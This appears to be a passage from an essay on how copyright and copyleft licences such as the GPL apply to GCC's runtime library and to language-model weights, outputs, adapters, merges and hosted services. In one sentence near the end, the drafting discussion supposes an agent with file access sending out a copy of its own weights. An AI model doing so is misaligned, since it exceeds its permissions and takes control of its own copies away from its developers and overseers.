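GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, turns source code into programs a processor can run. A finished program usually contains more than the compiler's translation of the programmer's own lines. If a program has to divide two very large whole numbers and the processor has no instruction for it, GCC inserts a call to a division routine in its runtime library, a collection of ready-made code, and a copy of that routine can end up in the finished file. Gilmore thought in 1988 that GCC's output contained no copyrighted GNU code, which is roughly true of the translation but not of a program that includes such a routine.

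*Welcome (Finally!) to the GCC Runtime Library Exception* (Kuhn, 2009) reaches the same conclusion about GCC as for Bison. The finished file is a derivative of both the programmer's source code and GCC's library, so if the library were under the plain GPL, everything compiled with GCC would have to be under the GPL too. Stallman saw this while writing the first version of GCC, and exceptions for the library date from the late 1980s. An earlier exception, which survives in android-kvm's copy of the Linux source, gave "unlimited permission" to link the compiled library file with other programs.

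The Free Software Foundation gave its reasons in its *GCC Runtime Library Exception Rationale and FAQ*. It did not want to help anyone write closed software, but forbidding such software "seemed likely to backfire". Using a few small libraries to control what people did with an entire compiler also seemed like "the tail wagging the dog".

In 2009 it made the permission conditional. Edelsohn (2009), in *New GCC Runtime Library Exception*, announced the new text on 27 January, and the current version, 3.1, followed on 31 March. The reason was a plan to let GCC accept plugins, which are add-ons that other people write. While GCC works, it holds the program in an internal form called an intermediate representation, and it makes most of its improvements to that form. The drafters feared the following sequence:

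1. Somebody writes a small plugin that saves the intermediate representation to disk.
2. A closed program reads the file, makes the code faster and writes it back.
3. The plugin loads the improved version into GCC, which finishes the job.

The plugin would have to be under the GPL, but it would be trivial. The valuable part would be the closed optimiser, which the GPL would probably not cover. Kuhn compares the optimiser to OpenOffice, which can read and write Microsoft Word files without being a derivative of Word.

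David Edelsohn and the lawyer Eben Moglen, among others, found a way around this. Compiled programs contain GCC's library, so the Foundation could permit their distribution on closed terms only if no closed software was used to compile them. The maker of a closed optimiser could still sell it, but customers would have to release under the GPL whatever they compiled with it.

SPDX's *GCC Runtime Library exception 3.1* has the resulting text. A compilation process is "Eligible" if it uses GCC, alone or with GPL-compatible software, or if it uses nothing based on GCC at all. The process starts with code in a language designed for people to write and ends with code that is ready for an assembler or linker, the tools that do the last steps. The Foundation's FAQ works through the main cases:

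- A closed tool may generate or prepare the source code, because that happens before the process starts.
- A closed assembler or linker may finish the job, because by then the process is over.
- A programmer may compile some files with GCC and others with a closed compiler, and combine them afterwards.
- A programmer may use a closed compiler throughout and still link the program to GCC's C++ library.
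- If a closed plugin changes the code while GCC is compiling it, the programmer loses the permission and must distribute the compiled code under the GPL.

The drafters were trying to stop people from building closed extensions to GCC, so a mixture of GCC and closed software is not acceptable. An entirely closed compiler is acceptable because someone who uses a different compiler isn't extending GCC.

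In a summary on the GCC (2009) mailing list, a developer pointed out that the January text could accidentally deny the exception to programs that people compiled with GCC from Java byte code, a half-translated form of Java programs. People normally produced the byte code with a compiler that was not GPL-compatible, and byte code was probably not a "high-level, non-intermediate language". Version 3.1 names Java byte code as an acceptable starting point.

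Chris Lattner, an Apple engineer who had started the competing compiler project LLVM, raised a more basic objection in the September 2008 thread *Re: Apple, iPhone, and GPLv3 troubles*. He called it "very strange" to regulate compiler plugins through the licence for runtime libraries, and noted that alternative libraries were already widely available. The developer who replied did not dispute this, and explained that the Foundation did not really want to permit plugins, while many GCC developers, himself included, thought them very important.

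Lattner had found the limit of the method. If a programmer replaces all of GCC's library code with someone else's, the finished program contains none of the Foundation's material. The programmer then doesn't need the Foundation's permission to distribute it, no matter how they made it.

### The "lion's share" theory

In all three cases, the Foundation looked for its own code in the output and then asked whether there was enough of it to matter. Some American authorities suggest that a program's copyright could reach further, extending to the output if the program "does the lion's share of the work" and the user's role is so "marginal" that the output reflects the program's contents.

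The Ninth Circuit considered the theory in a case about SDS/2, a program that produces drawings of steel parts from data that the user enters. A contractor in China had used an unauthorised copy to make drawings, which an American company sold. In *Design Data Corporation v. Unigate Enterprise, Inc*, Judge Hawkins (2017) assumed without deciding that copyright could extend to output in this way, but the claim failed because SDS/2's owner had no evidence that the program did most of the work or that the user's input was marginal.

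Rearden, a company with rights in MOVA, a program that captures actors' faces, made this argument against film studios. Loeb & Loeb's *Rearden LLC v. Walt Disney Company* (2018) reports that the trial court acknowledged the same possibility. In a later case about the character Thanos, the court found that MOVA's output files were not copyrightable expression. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Rearden LLC v. TWDC Enterprises 18 Corp* (2023), Rearden had acknowledged that the directors did the lion's share of the creative work.

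### A model writes a sorting function

Suppose a developer releases a language model's weights and inference code under GPL version 3. A programmer asks the model for a Python function that sorts customer records by date, and the model produces fifteen lines that use merge sort, a standard method.

The function contains none of the inference code or the weights. Bison copies a skeleton written by its developers into every parser it generates, but nobody on the model's development team wrote these fifteen lines. Under the Foundation's test, the function is not a covered work, so the model's licence does not stop the programmer from putting it in a closed product.

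Small changes to the example lead to different answers. If the programmer had asked the model to speed up a colleague's function, the colleague might have a claim, like the owner of the C program in the Rust example. If the developer's coding tool added the same 400-line GPL-licensed helper module to every answer, the programmer would be in the position of a Bison user before 1995. If someone asked the model how to run a language model and it reproduced its own GPL-licensed inference code, the GPL would cover that answer because the answer would be a copy of the program.

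If the fifteen lines matched code in the training data, a Bison-style exception from the model's developer would not waive the rights of that code's author. But the author's claim would often be weak for a short sorting function, and stronger for a large sorting library. As the Software Freedom Law Center explains, copyright does not protect code whose form is entirely dictated by practical or technical considerations, and even a completely new algorithm may go unprotected if there are few ways to write it. A short merge sort leaves a programmer little to choose except the names and the layout.

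The lion's share theory is harder for the programmer to answer. A one-sentence request is a marginal contribution on almost any view, so the programmer could not use the argument that defeated the owners of SDS/2 and MOVA. The model's developer would still have to show that the function reflects the program's contents, as a video game's display plainly does when it shows artwork from the game's own files. The developer could argue that the function reflects patterns held in the weights, but merge sort is a method, which copyright does not protect, and the developer did not write the lines that express it. The claim is therefore weak, though neither the SDS/2 nor the MOVA rulings dealt with a program of this kind.

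If a court accepted such a claim, the GPL's output clause would not help the programmer, because the GPL defines a covered work by reference to copyright law. An express permission would help, and a developer who wanted users to be sure of their position could add one to the licence, as the Foundation did for Bison.

A developer might instead want to follow GCC's example and free outputs only for people who ran the model with open software. The Foundation can enforce its condition through copyright because the compiled programs contain its library. The fifteen lines of merge sort contain nothing that belongs to the model developer, so the developer would need the user to agree to the condition by contract.

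## Whether anyone can own copyright in weights or outputs

If nobody owns copyright in a file, people can ignore a copyleft licence that comes with it, because they don't need permission to copy or change the file. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code*, a guide from the Free Software Foundation Europe, concludes that if a program written by a language model is not copyrightable, nobody has the right to put it under licence terms, including copyleft.

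Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright probably covers neither a model's weights nor its outputs. Chae and colleagues also think copyright is unlikely, though they note the lack of settled precedent.

### Authorship and function

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, make two objections to copyright in weights. One is that no human chose the numbers. Under the Copyright Office's test, a human must have had "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" the elements that make it a work of authorship. Developers choose the data and the training method, but the training code calculates the values. For example, researchers who want a model to express a certain political outlook train it on texts with that outlook until its answers lean the same way.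 Henderson and Lemley compare this to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and suggest the trainer may have even less control than someone who writes a prompt.

Henderson and Lemley's other objection to copyright in weights is that weights are functional. Copyright does not protect procedures, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output. They admit that this argument is harder to make when someone copies an entire file, as a person who downloads a model does. In most of the court cases about function, the defendant had copied one functional element of a program, such as its interface, and written new code for the rest.

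The objection that weights are functional is also weaker, because copyright protects ordinary programs, which are functional too. The case against copyright in weights therefore depends mostly on authorship.

### The comparison with object code

A machine produces object code, the 1s and 0s that a processor runs, and almost nobody can read it. An American appeals court still held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copyright protects it. A developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection, with the training code and data as the source code, training as a kind of compiling, and the weights as the compiled form of something that people wrote.

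Henderson and Lemley reject the comparison between weights and object code because object code comes mostly from text that a programmer wrote by hand. The compiler translates the programmer's expression into another notation, whereas weights do not clearly reflect anyone's authorship.

The toy function ax + b supports them. The finished function contains none of the training code, and the same code would have produced different values of a and b from different examples. The data is closer than the training code to being the "source" of the weights. But developers collect most of their data from other people's websites and books, so an ownership argument based on the data would tend to favour the people who wrote those.

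### Choices in training

Photography offers developers a better comparison. In *Burrow-Giles* (1884), which FSFE describes, the US Supreme Court considered whether a photograph was merely the product of a machine, and held that the photographer was its author because he had arranged the subject and the scene before the camera did the mechanical part. A developer also makes many choices before the mechanical part begins, such as which sources to include, how much of each to use, and what behaviour to reward. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) treats it as an open question whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters makes the trainer an author.

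Unlike a photographer's choices, which are visible in the picture, a developer's choices about training data can't be found by looking at the weights. If a developer doubles the share of French poetry in the data, the model will probably write better French verse, but the developer cannot predict the value of any weight.

A developer might instead claim copyright in the selection of the data. American law protects a compilation of facts or other people's works if the selection or arrangement is creative. In *Feist* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a telephone directory failed this test. Henderson and Lemley doubt that most training sets would pass. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filter it automatically. Taking everything available on the internet is not a creative selection. Franceschelli and colleagues think the smaller sets people use for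 fine-tuning are more likely to qualify.

But copyright in the data set would not automatically extend to the weights. The developer would have to show that the model is substantially similar to the protected selection. According to Henderson and Lemley, some examples shape a model significantly while others barely affect it, so a model seldom reproduces a selection recognisably.

The developer could also write its own texts, train the model until it memorised them, and claim that the weights contain copies. Henderson and Lemley don't expect developers to try this, because it would help authors who sue AI companies to prove their own claim that weights contain copies.

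A developer's strongest copyright claim is to the inference code, because programmers write it. A copyleft licence on that code would be valid but would give little control over the model, because the code is fairly simple and many other programs can load the same weights.

### The European database right

European law gives people who invest in making a database a separate right in it, whether or not the database is creative. Franceschelli and colleagues think a developer could arguably use this right to protect weights as "collections of independently retrievable floating-point numbers". They would extend the same protection to a fine-tuned model's weights. This would suit developers, who could point to the money they spent without having to prove that anyone was an author. Unlike a contract, the right would also bind people who never agreed to it.

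There are two likely objections to relying on the EU database right. First, it is doubtful that a file of weights is a collection of independent items, because a single weight means nothing without the others, whereas an entry in a telephone directory is useful by itself. Second, the developer spent its money calculating new numbers rather than gathering existing ones. Even if a European court dismissed both objections, the United States has no equivalent right, so a licence that relied on it could enforce copyleft in the EU but not in the United States.

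### Outputs and the human author

American courts have ruled more directly on outputs than on weights. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system called the Creativity Machine that generated a picture titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), he applied to register the picture with the machine as its sole author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a district court upheld the refusal.

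The federal appeals court in Washington agreed on 18 March 2025, holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being", as quoted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, without comment, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). That ended the case, but Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up human authorship in another one.

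Thaler lost because he named the machine as the author. Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* notes that the appeals court did not decide whether a person who makes and uses an AI system can be the author of its output.

The Copyright Office had addressed that question in a report two months before the ruling. U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) says that copyright protects an output only where a human has determined enough of its expressive elements. A person can do this by feeding in their own work, if it remains perceptible in the result, or by creatively arranging or changing what the model produces. Prompting is not enough. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the Office's reason, that with current technology "prompts alone do not provide sufficient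 human control". According to FSFE, the Office also notes that the same prompt can produce different outputs and that the system fills in whatever the prompt left out. The Office compares repeatedly revising a prompt to rolling the dice again.

A case in Colorado may test this view. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place at the Colorado State Fair. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* reports that he refined the image through more than 600 prompts, and that he argues that using AI is no different from using a camera. The Copyright Office replied in a January 2026 court filing that Allen had supplied ideas and picked his favourite result, and that neither made him the author of the generated image, however much effort it took.

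Allen had also edited the image in Photoshop, and the Office was willing to register those edits if he disclaimed the part that Midjourney generated, but he refused. The Office has registered thousands of works that people made with AI, so it was objecting to Allen's claim over the entire picture. According to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), the case was still pending on 28 May 2026. A ruling for the Office might settle less than people hope, because the Office argues that the judge should defer to its factual findings, including its finding on how much control Allen had.

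European law leads to similar results. FSFE explains that the EU's Court of Justice requires a work to reflect its author's personality through free and creative choices. A Prague court ruled in 2023 that writing a prompt does not generally make someone the author of the resulting image, and a Munich court later dismissed a claim to three logos made with AI. But the Munich court left open the possibility that a user could hold copyright in an output if their successive prompts gave it a personal character.

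These rules affect free-software projects that accept code from language models. A developer who designs a program's structure and has a model write some of its functions can probably own the program as a whole and license it under the GPL. FSFE compares this to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with Midjourney illustrations. The Copyright Office recognised copyright in the author's text and her arrangement of the pictures, but not in the pictures. By the same reasoning, anyone could copy a wholly generated function out of a GPL program and ignore the licence, if they copied none of the human author's work with it.

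### The British and Irish rule

British copyright law does not always require a human creator. For computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. Section 21(f) of Ireland's Copyright and Related Rights Act 2000 is almost the same, which conflicts with the general EU position. FSFE notes that British courts have not yet applied section 9(3) to the output of a language model.

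When a user prompts a model, the person who makes the arrangements could be the user, who chose to create this particular text, or the developer, who built the system that generated it. If a court decided it was the developer, a copyleft licence on the model might give some control over its outputs in Britain that it would not give in the United States.

The rule might also help a developer claim copyright in weights. The developer could argue that it arranged the training and is therefore the author of whatever the training produced. But it would first have to persuade a court that a file of weights is a literary work, the category that includes computer programs, and that the file is original even though no human wrote it.

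### Unowned outputs and infringing outputs

Lawyers say an output is in the public domain when its creation gave nobody a new copyright. Whether the user owns an output depends on what the user contributed. Either way, the output may infringe someone else's copyright if it copied their material.

| Output | Does the user own copyright in it? | Does it infringe another person's copyright? |
|---|---|---|
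| A new poem from a one-line prompt | Probably not in the United States or most of the EU | No, if it copies no protected expression |
| A songwriter's lyrics, repeated from the training data | No | Probably, unless the songwriter has given permission or a legal exception applies |
| The user's own program with its bugs fixed | Yes, in whatever remains of the user's writing | No |
| A close conversion of someone else's C program into Rust | Probably not in the conversion | Yes, unless the program's licence permits it |

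The terms of AI services do not remove this risk. OpenAI assigns users its rights in outputs "if any", and Anthropic uses similar wording, but neither company can give away the songwriter's rights. A person who uses the lyrics in an advertisement may therefore be unable to stop competitors from copying the advertisement, and may also have to pay the songwriter.

### Conditions and promises

If copyright in weights fails, developers can still turn to contract law. American law enforces some licence terms through copyright and others only through contract. A condition limits the permission itself, as in "you may distribute copies provided that you include the source", so somebody who distributes copies without the source infringes copyright. A covenant is a promise that accompanies the permission, and breaking it is only a breach of contract.

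Henderson and Lemley cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), in which a federal appeals court held that the terms of an open-source licence were "enforceable copyright conditions", so an author could sue for infringement when somebody ignored them. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court added that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. The GPL's main duties easily meet that test because they apply when somebody distributes the program.

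If a file can't be copyrighted, people can distribute it without permission, so a condition on that permission has no effect. The developer has to show instead that the user promised to follow the license. That would be hard under version 3 of the GPL, which doesn't require people to accept it before they receive or run a copy.

### Agreement by download

According to Henderson and Lemley, most American courts require only reasonable notice of a website's terms and a conspicuous link to them before finding that a user has agreed. Clicking "I agree" is enough, and people must do this to download Meta's Llama models or Stability AI's image models from the official pages.

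Many users get models without having to agree to any terms. Other people re-upload copies with the terms changed or missing, and Henderson and Lemley found an outside website that offered Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with no terms on the page. Sometimes the developer makes agreement hard to prove. Chae and colleagues report that Alibaba published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but that neither the models' documentation nor their licences refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 models in their survey. Courts have been sceptical of terms that appear only behind a link that a user had no reason to notice.

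A company's terms also don't bind everyone who uses material from its site. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a court rejected Meta's claim against Bright Data for collecting public data from Facebook and Instagram. Meta's terms did not apply because Bright Data had collected the data without logging in.

### When federal law displaces a contract

Even a clear agreement may be unenforceable because of preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In the United States, copyright is federal law and contract is mostly state law. Section 301(a) of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are "equivalent" to copyright. To decide whether a state-law claim is equivalent, most courts ask whether it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from an infringement claim.

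Courts disagree about whether a promise is enough to save a contract claim from preemption by copyright law. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Judge Easterbrook enforced a term inside a software package that banned commercial use of a database. He reasoned that a contract affects only the people who made it, whereas copyright affects everyone. Many courts follow him, and they almost never find a contract preempted.

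The federal appeals court in New York took a different view in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, and its terms banned copying. It accused Google of displaying its transcriptions in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of contract. The court held that the claim sought control over reproduction and derivative use, which only copyright law can give.

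A developer does not avoid preemption of its contract terms just because weights fall outside copyright. Several courts have applied preemption to facts and ideas as well, and Henderson and Lemley think this is right, because otherwise a company could use a contract to restrict what Congress deliberately left free.

Judge Alsup went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a case about the collection and sale of public posts from the social network X. He concluded that X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law by creating a "private copyright system" over material that X did not own. He was more worried about standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people than about deals negotiated between two sophisticated parties. This is only a trial court's decision, but the same concern could also apply to the licence on a popular model, which sets standard terms for anyone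 who uses it.

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to fare worst under these rulings. They think bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating real people, have a better chance because they serve purposes other than controlling copies. Copyleft is harder to classify. A rule that modified versions may be distributed only under the same licence controls copying and derivatives, so it looks much like the right that Genius tried to create. A duty to hand over training code is more like a promise to pay, which courts have usually enforced. Courts might therefore enforce a contractual duty to share source even where they would not enforce the other copyleft terms.

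### A, B and C

Suppose A, an American company, releases a model's weights under a copyleft licence. Anyone may use the model, but whoever distributes it must pass on the licence, and whoever distributes a modified version must also publish the code and data used to make the changes. A's download page requires users to click "I agree". B clicks, downloads the weights, and reposts them on another site under a new name without the licence. C finds B's copy, fine-tunes it on records of customer complaints, and sells the result as a closed product.

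If copyright protects the weights, A has a claim against both B and C. B's permission to distribute the file depended on passing on the licence. C has never seen the licence, but C copied and changed A's work and has no permission from anyone else. The easiest way for C to resolve the claim is probably to accept A's terms and publish what they require.

If copyright does not protect the weights, A can sue B for breaking a promise. A would probably get past preemption in a court that follows *ProCD*, but it might not in New York, since B's promise was about distributing copies. Even if A won, it might gain little, because it gave the model away and would struggle to prove it had lost money. An order to remove the file from B's page would not recover copies other people had already downloaded.

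A has no contract with C, who merely found the file on the internet. If C had persuaded B to repost it, A might claim that C interfered with its contract with B, but when X brought a claim of that kind against Bright Data, Judge Alsup held that federal law displaced it.

The outcome for C would probably be the same if B had left the licence in place. C would then know A's terms but could decline them, since using an unprotected file requires no permission. A could try to prevent this by making B promise to have every later downloader click to accept the terms. But if somebody broke that promise, the terms wouldn't bind anyone who got the model from that person's copy. Under an ordinary GPL licence, removing the notice doesn't free anyone from the terms, because the original author's copyright still applies to every copy.

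A might do better in the EU. If the database right covers weights and A qualifies for it, A could sue C there without showing that C had agreed to any terms. If A released its own inference code with the weights and C shipped that code in its product, A could also sue over the code in the United States or the EU, but C could then switch to another program that loads the same weights.

In 2023, Meta was in a position similar to A's when other people posted copies of its LLaMA model. It sent takedown notices to GitHub, which depend on a claim of copyright. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

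## Releasing weights under the GPL: what the licence would reach

Suppose that copyright protects weights, and that a developer releases a language model's weights and inference code under version 3 of the GPL. The Free Software Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL* says the licence can be used for any kind of work, as long as it is clear what the work's "source code" is. People disagree about what counts as source code for weights.

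Chae and colleagues think far more things could count as derivatives of a model than of a program. Their list includes fine-tuned models, outputs, models distilled from those outputs, and several models working together as agents. The GPL would reach only those that need copyright permission.

### Prompting a model and building an agent

Prompting resembles a system call, because the user sends a request and gets an answer while the weights stay in their file. The GPL does not normally cover the answer, as with the merge-sort function, and it does not cover the prompt either. According to the Foundation's FAQ, a script is "just data" to the interpreter that runs it, so the interpreter's licence cannot restrict it. The same reasoning applies to a prompt, even one with twenty pages of instructions.

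The system-call comparison fits model outputs poorly. A system call returns a status number or the user's own data, so Torvalds had no reason to mention results in his note, but a user may want to sell a model's answer.

An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and acts on the answers, for example by reading a customer's email and booking a repair. It corresponds to a user program. If the agent and the model run as separate processes and exchange text, the developer can probably choose any licence for the agent. The Foundation regards pipes, sockets and command-line arguments as normal ways for separate programs to communicate, and ifrOSS's *When does independently developed software have to be licensed under the GPL?* gives the same answer.

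But an agent need not be separated from a model the way the processor separates a user program from the kernel. A phone app can load the weights into its own memory and run them there. The Foundation believes that modules designed to run linked together in shared memory are almost surely one program, so a closed app could not safely include the developer's GPL inference code. The app's maker could switch to permissively licensed inference code, but would still be shipping GPL weights inside a closed product.

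The GPL allows an app under a different licence to be distributed with GPL-licensed weights if the two are an "aggregate" of independent works, but not if they form a larger program. There is a good case that an app is independent if it works equally well with ten different models. The case is weaker if the app reads one model's internal calculations, because the Free Software Foundation treats the exchange of complex internal data as a sign that two parts form a single program.

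### Fine-tuning and quantising

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, and the result corresponds to a modified kernel. A bank that fine-tunes the model on its own letters has no duties until it distributes the new weights. It must then license them under the GPL and supply whatever counts as their source.

Proving that someone copied the weights would differ from proving that they copied a kernel, where a developer can point to thousands of original lines that remain in the modified version. Fine-tuning may change every number in the file slightly, for example from 0.0312 to 0.0309. The owner would then have to show that billions of weights are close to the originals, a similarity that would be very hard to explain as a coincidence.

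A company that trained the whole base model would not have to separate its work from other people's, as Hellwig had to with his lines of code. But if three companies fine-tune the model one after another, nobody can say which part of a weight of 0.0309 belongs to which company.

Quantising a model stores each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. A 4096 by 4096 matrix of weights takes up about 33.6 megabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 8.4 megabytes at 4 bits. The nearest kernel equivalent is compiling Linux for a smaller device. The GPL applies to anyone who distributes the smaller file, whether it counts as a copy or a modified version. OpenAtom's *开放原子模型许可证 第一版*, a Chinese model licence, names quantisation as a way of making a derivative model.

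Quantising differs from compiling because it destroys information. Anyone with the kernel's source can compile it again for a larger device, but nobody can recover the 16-bit weights from the 4-bit ones. If a company fine-tuned the model and released only a quantised version, recipients could argue that the GPL entitles them to the 16-bit weights too, because the licence requires the preferred form for making changes.

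### Publishing an adapter

Many developers don't change the base weights at all. They train an adapter, most often by a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Take one layer of a model, which multiplies its input x by a matrix W of 4096 by 4096 weights. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices: A, with 8 rows and 4096 columns, and B, with 4096 rows and 8 columns. The layer then calculates

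Wx + B(Ax)

instead of Wx. The number 8 is the adapter's rank.

W holds 16,777,216 numbers. A and B hold 32,768 each, or 65,536 together, which is 1/256 as many as W. The adapter file contains none of the base weights, but it is useless without them because B(Ax) is only a correction to Wx.

The kernel counterpart of an adapter is a loadable module, which is also a separate file that does nothing alone. But a module usually contains the names of the kernel functions it calls and may include code from the kernel's headers, whereas an adapter contains nothing from the base model. An adapter also interferes more deeply, because it alters the result of every layer it is attached to, while a typical driver adds support for a device and leaves the rest of the kernel unchanged.

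The Foundation's view of plug-ins implies that an adapter would probably have to be under the GPL or a compatible licence. Its FAQ treats a program and its plug-ins as one work if they are dynamically linked, call each other's functions and share data structures. For example, the GNU Project says that GCC and its plug-ins clearly form one extended program because the plug-ins "receive and modify GCC's internal data structures". An adapter similarly receives and modifies the numbers passing through a model.

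American case law now points the other way. Rimini Street, a competitor of the software company Oracle, wrote programs that worked only with Oracle's PeopleSoft software. In *Oracle International Corporation v. Rimini Street, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit vacated a ruling that these programs were derivative works even if they contained none of Oracle's code. The court reasoned that derivative status "does not turn on interoperability, even exclusive interoperability" (quoted in Tushnet, 2024, *Celebration on Rimini Street as it achieves significant (c)/Lanham Act victories*). To be derivative, the new work must substantially incorporate the old one.

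In *9th Circuit Clarifies Derivative Works of Software*, Meeker (2025) thinks the decision may change how people understand copyleft, because readings of the GPL and AGPL depend heavily on the idea that integrating code creates a derivative work. An adapter that works with only one base model is in nearly the same position as Rimini's programs.

The base model's owner could first reply that the court also accepts nonliteral incorporation. Training calculated A and B by running examples through W, so they reflect W even though they don't repeat it. But this shows only that the adapter depends on the base model, and dependence was not enough in Rimini's case.

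The other reply is an older case from the same court, *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), about the video game Duke Nukem 3D. According to OpenJurist's *154 F3d 1107*, the game had three components: an engine, a library of artwork, and files that described the levels. Micro Star sold level files that players had made. These files contained instructions for the game, not the artwork itself, but the court held that they were infringing derivative works. LexPlug's *Micro Star v. Formgen, Inc* explains that the files used the game's characters and setting to tell new stories, which infringed the owner's right to make sequels.

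Rimini's case is a closer precedent for an adapter than the level-file case. An adapter does resemble a level file in needing somebody else's engine and content, but the level files were a problem because of the story that appeared on the screen. An adapter that makes a model better at writing legal letters contains no story that belongs to the model's owner. Neither decision binds courts outside the western United States.

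If an adapter is not a derivative, the developer's choice of packaging has a large effect:

- A developer can calculate W + BA and distribute the result as a single matrix. This is a modified copy of the base weights, so the GPL applies.
- A developer can put the base weights and the adapter in one download. The GPL's rule on aggregates excludes works that are "by their nature extensions of the covered work", so the adapter would probably have to be under the GPL too.
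- A developer can sell the adapter alone and tell customers to download the base model from its original publisher. Each customer then combines the two privately, which the GPL permits without conditions.

Customers get the same model in all three cases, but the seller can probably keep the adapter closed in the last one. The seller isn't limited to small changes either, because at rank 2048 the adapter would hold as many numbers as W.

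The Foundation warns in its FAQ of a similar arrangement, in which one company makes a closed file and another distributes GPL software linked to it. It calls this "a hole in the GPL big enough to drive a truck through". Kernel developers can mark some functions as off limits to closed modules, but a file of weights has no mechanism for checking an adapter's licence.

### Merging two models

The simplest way to merge two models with the same architecture is to average their weights. If one toy model calculates 2x + 5 and the other 4x + 1, the merged model calculates 3x + 3. Real merges do this with billions of weights, often giving one model more influence than the other.

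Merging two models is usually compared to linking two libraries into one program. The Free Software Foundation has no doubt that modules in the same executable file form one program, and the GPL then applies to all of it. A merged model should be an even clearer case, since each of its weights comes from both parent models.

But linked libraries remain separate inside the program, so a programmer can find the GPL library, remove it and write a replacement. Nobody can remove the first toy model from 3x + 3 without already knowing the second. It is also unclear how small a share is too small to matter. The seven lines of copied code mentioned in the gperf manual could be counted, but an average contains no copied lines to count. If a merge gives a GPL model 1% of the influence, every number in the result still depends on that model, but a judge might not find a substantial part of it there.

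A merge of two models can be distributed only if their licences are compatible. A GPL model can be merged with one under Apache 2.0 if the result is released under the GPL. If the other model's licence forbids commercial use, nobody can distribute the merge, because the GPL does not allow the extra restriction. Under section 12 of the GPL, a person who cannot satisfy both sets of terms may not distribute the work at all.

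### Serving a model over a network

The GPL's network loophole also applies to models. A company that fine-tunes a GPL model and offers it through a website can keep the new weights private, just as a web host can keep its own changes to Linux private. In its FAQ on version 2, the Foundation called such public use "hardly 'private' use" and mentioned a possible remedy in version 3, but it later put the remedy in a separate licence, the AGPL.

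This gap matters more for models than for Linux. Many people receive a copy of the kernel inside a phone or a router, and the GPL applies to those copies. Large models need expensive hardware, so most people use them as a service.

Section 13 of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007) closes only part of the gap. The duty to offer source applies only "if you modify the Program", so somebody who hosts the original weights unchanged does not have to offer users the source. This matters little while users can get the same weights from the original developer.

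With a model, a host also has more ways to avoid modifying anything. It can change the model's behaviour with a long hidden prompt. It can also keep the adapter in a separate file, add B(Ax) to each layer's result as the model runs, and argue that W is still the unmodified program. The Foundation would presumably answer that the base and the adapter form one modified program. This is the same disagreement as over distributed adapters. The host could also argue that section 13 applies only if the modified version "supports such interaction", and that a file of numbers has no network interface. That argument is weaker, since the weights are useless except as part of a program that has one.

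### A system-call note for weights

A developer who wanted to give users the reassurance that Torvalds gave could add a sentence to the licence file. The following wording is only an illustration, and no project uses it:

> The copyright in these weights does not cover the model's outputs, or programs that only send the model inputs and receive its outputs. Using the model this way is normal use and does not create a derived work.

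| Action | Kernel counterpart | Result under the illustrative note |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | System call | Free, along with the answer |
| Building an agent that exchanges text with the model | User program | Free |
| Full fine-tuning | Modified kernel | No exemption; the GPL applies on distribution |
| Publishing an adapter | Loadable module | No exemption; depends on the law of derivative works |
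| Merging | Linking | No exemption; the GPL applies on distribution |
| Quantising | Compiling for a smaller device | No exemption; the GPL applies on distribution |
| Serving over a network | Running a modified Linux server | Users' programs and answers are free; the host had no duty to share under the GPL anyway |

The sentence works for ordinary prompting and for agents, but "inputs" and "outputs" are less exact than "system calls". A company could run a service that takes training examples as input and returns a fine-tuned model as output, then claim that the note exempts the new weights from the GPL. An agent with access to its own files could send someone a copy of its weights, and the note would appear to exempt that copy too. Under the GPL, whether an output is covered depends on its content, which avoids both problems. A better draft would therefore exclude from the exemption any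 output that contains all or part of the weights.

The note could also expressly exempt adapters from the licence. The Foundation's FAQ has a model for this, an exception that lets closed modules communicate with a GPL library solely through a named interface. But a developer who exempted adapters would give up any chance of making people share their fine-tuning, since almost anyone can fine-tune with an adapter instead of changing the base weights.

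Section 7 of the GPL lets people remove additional permissions from the copies they pass on. If the note were such a permission rather than an interpretation of the licence, a company could fine-tune the model and distribute it without the note.

### The MG Analyzer

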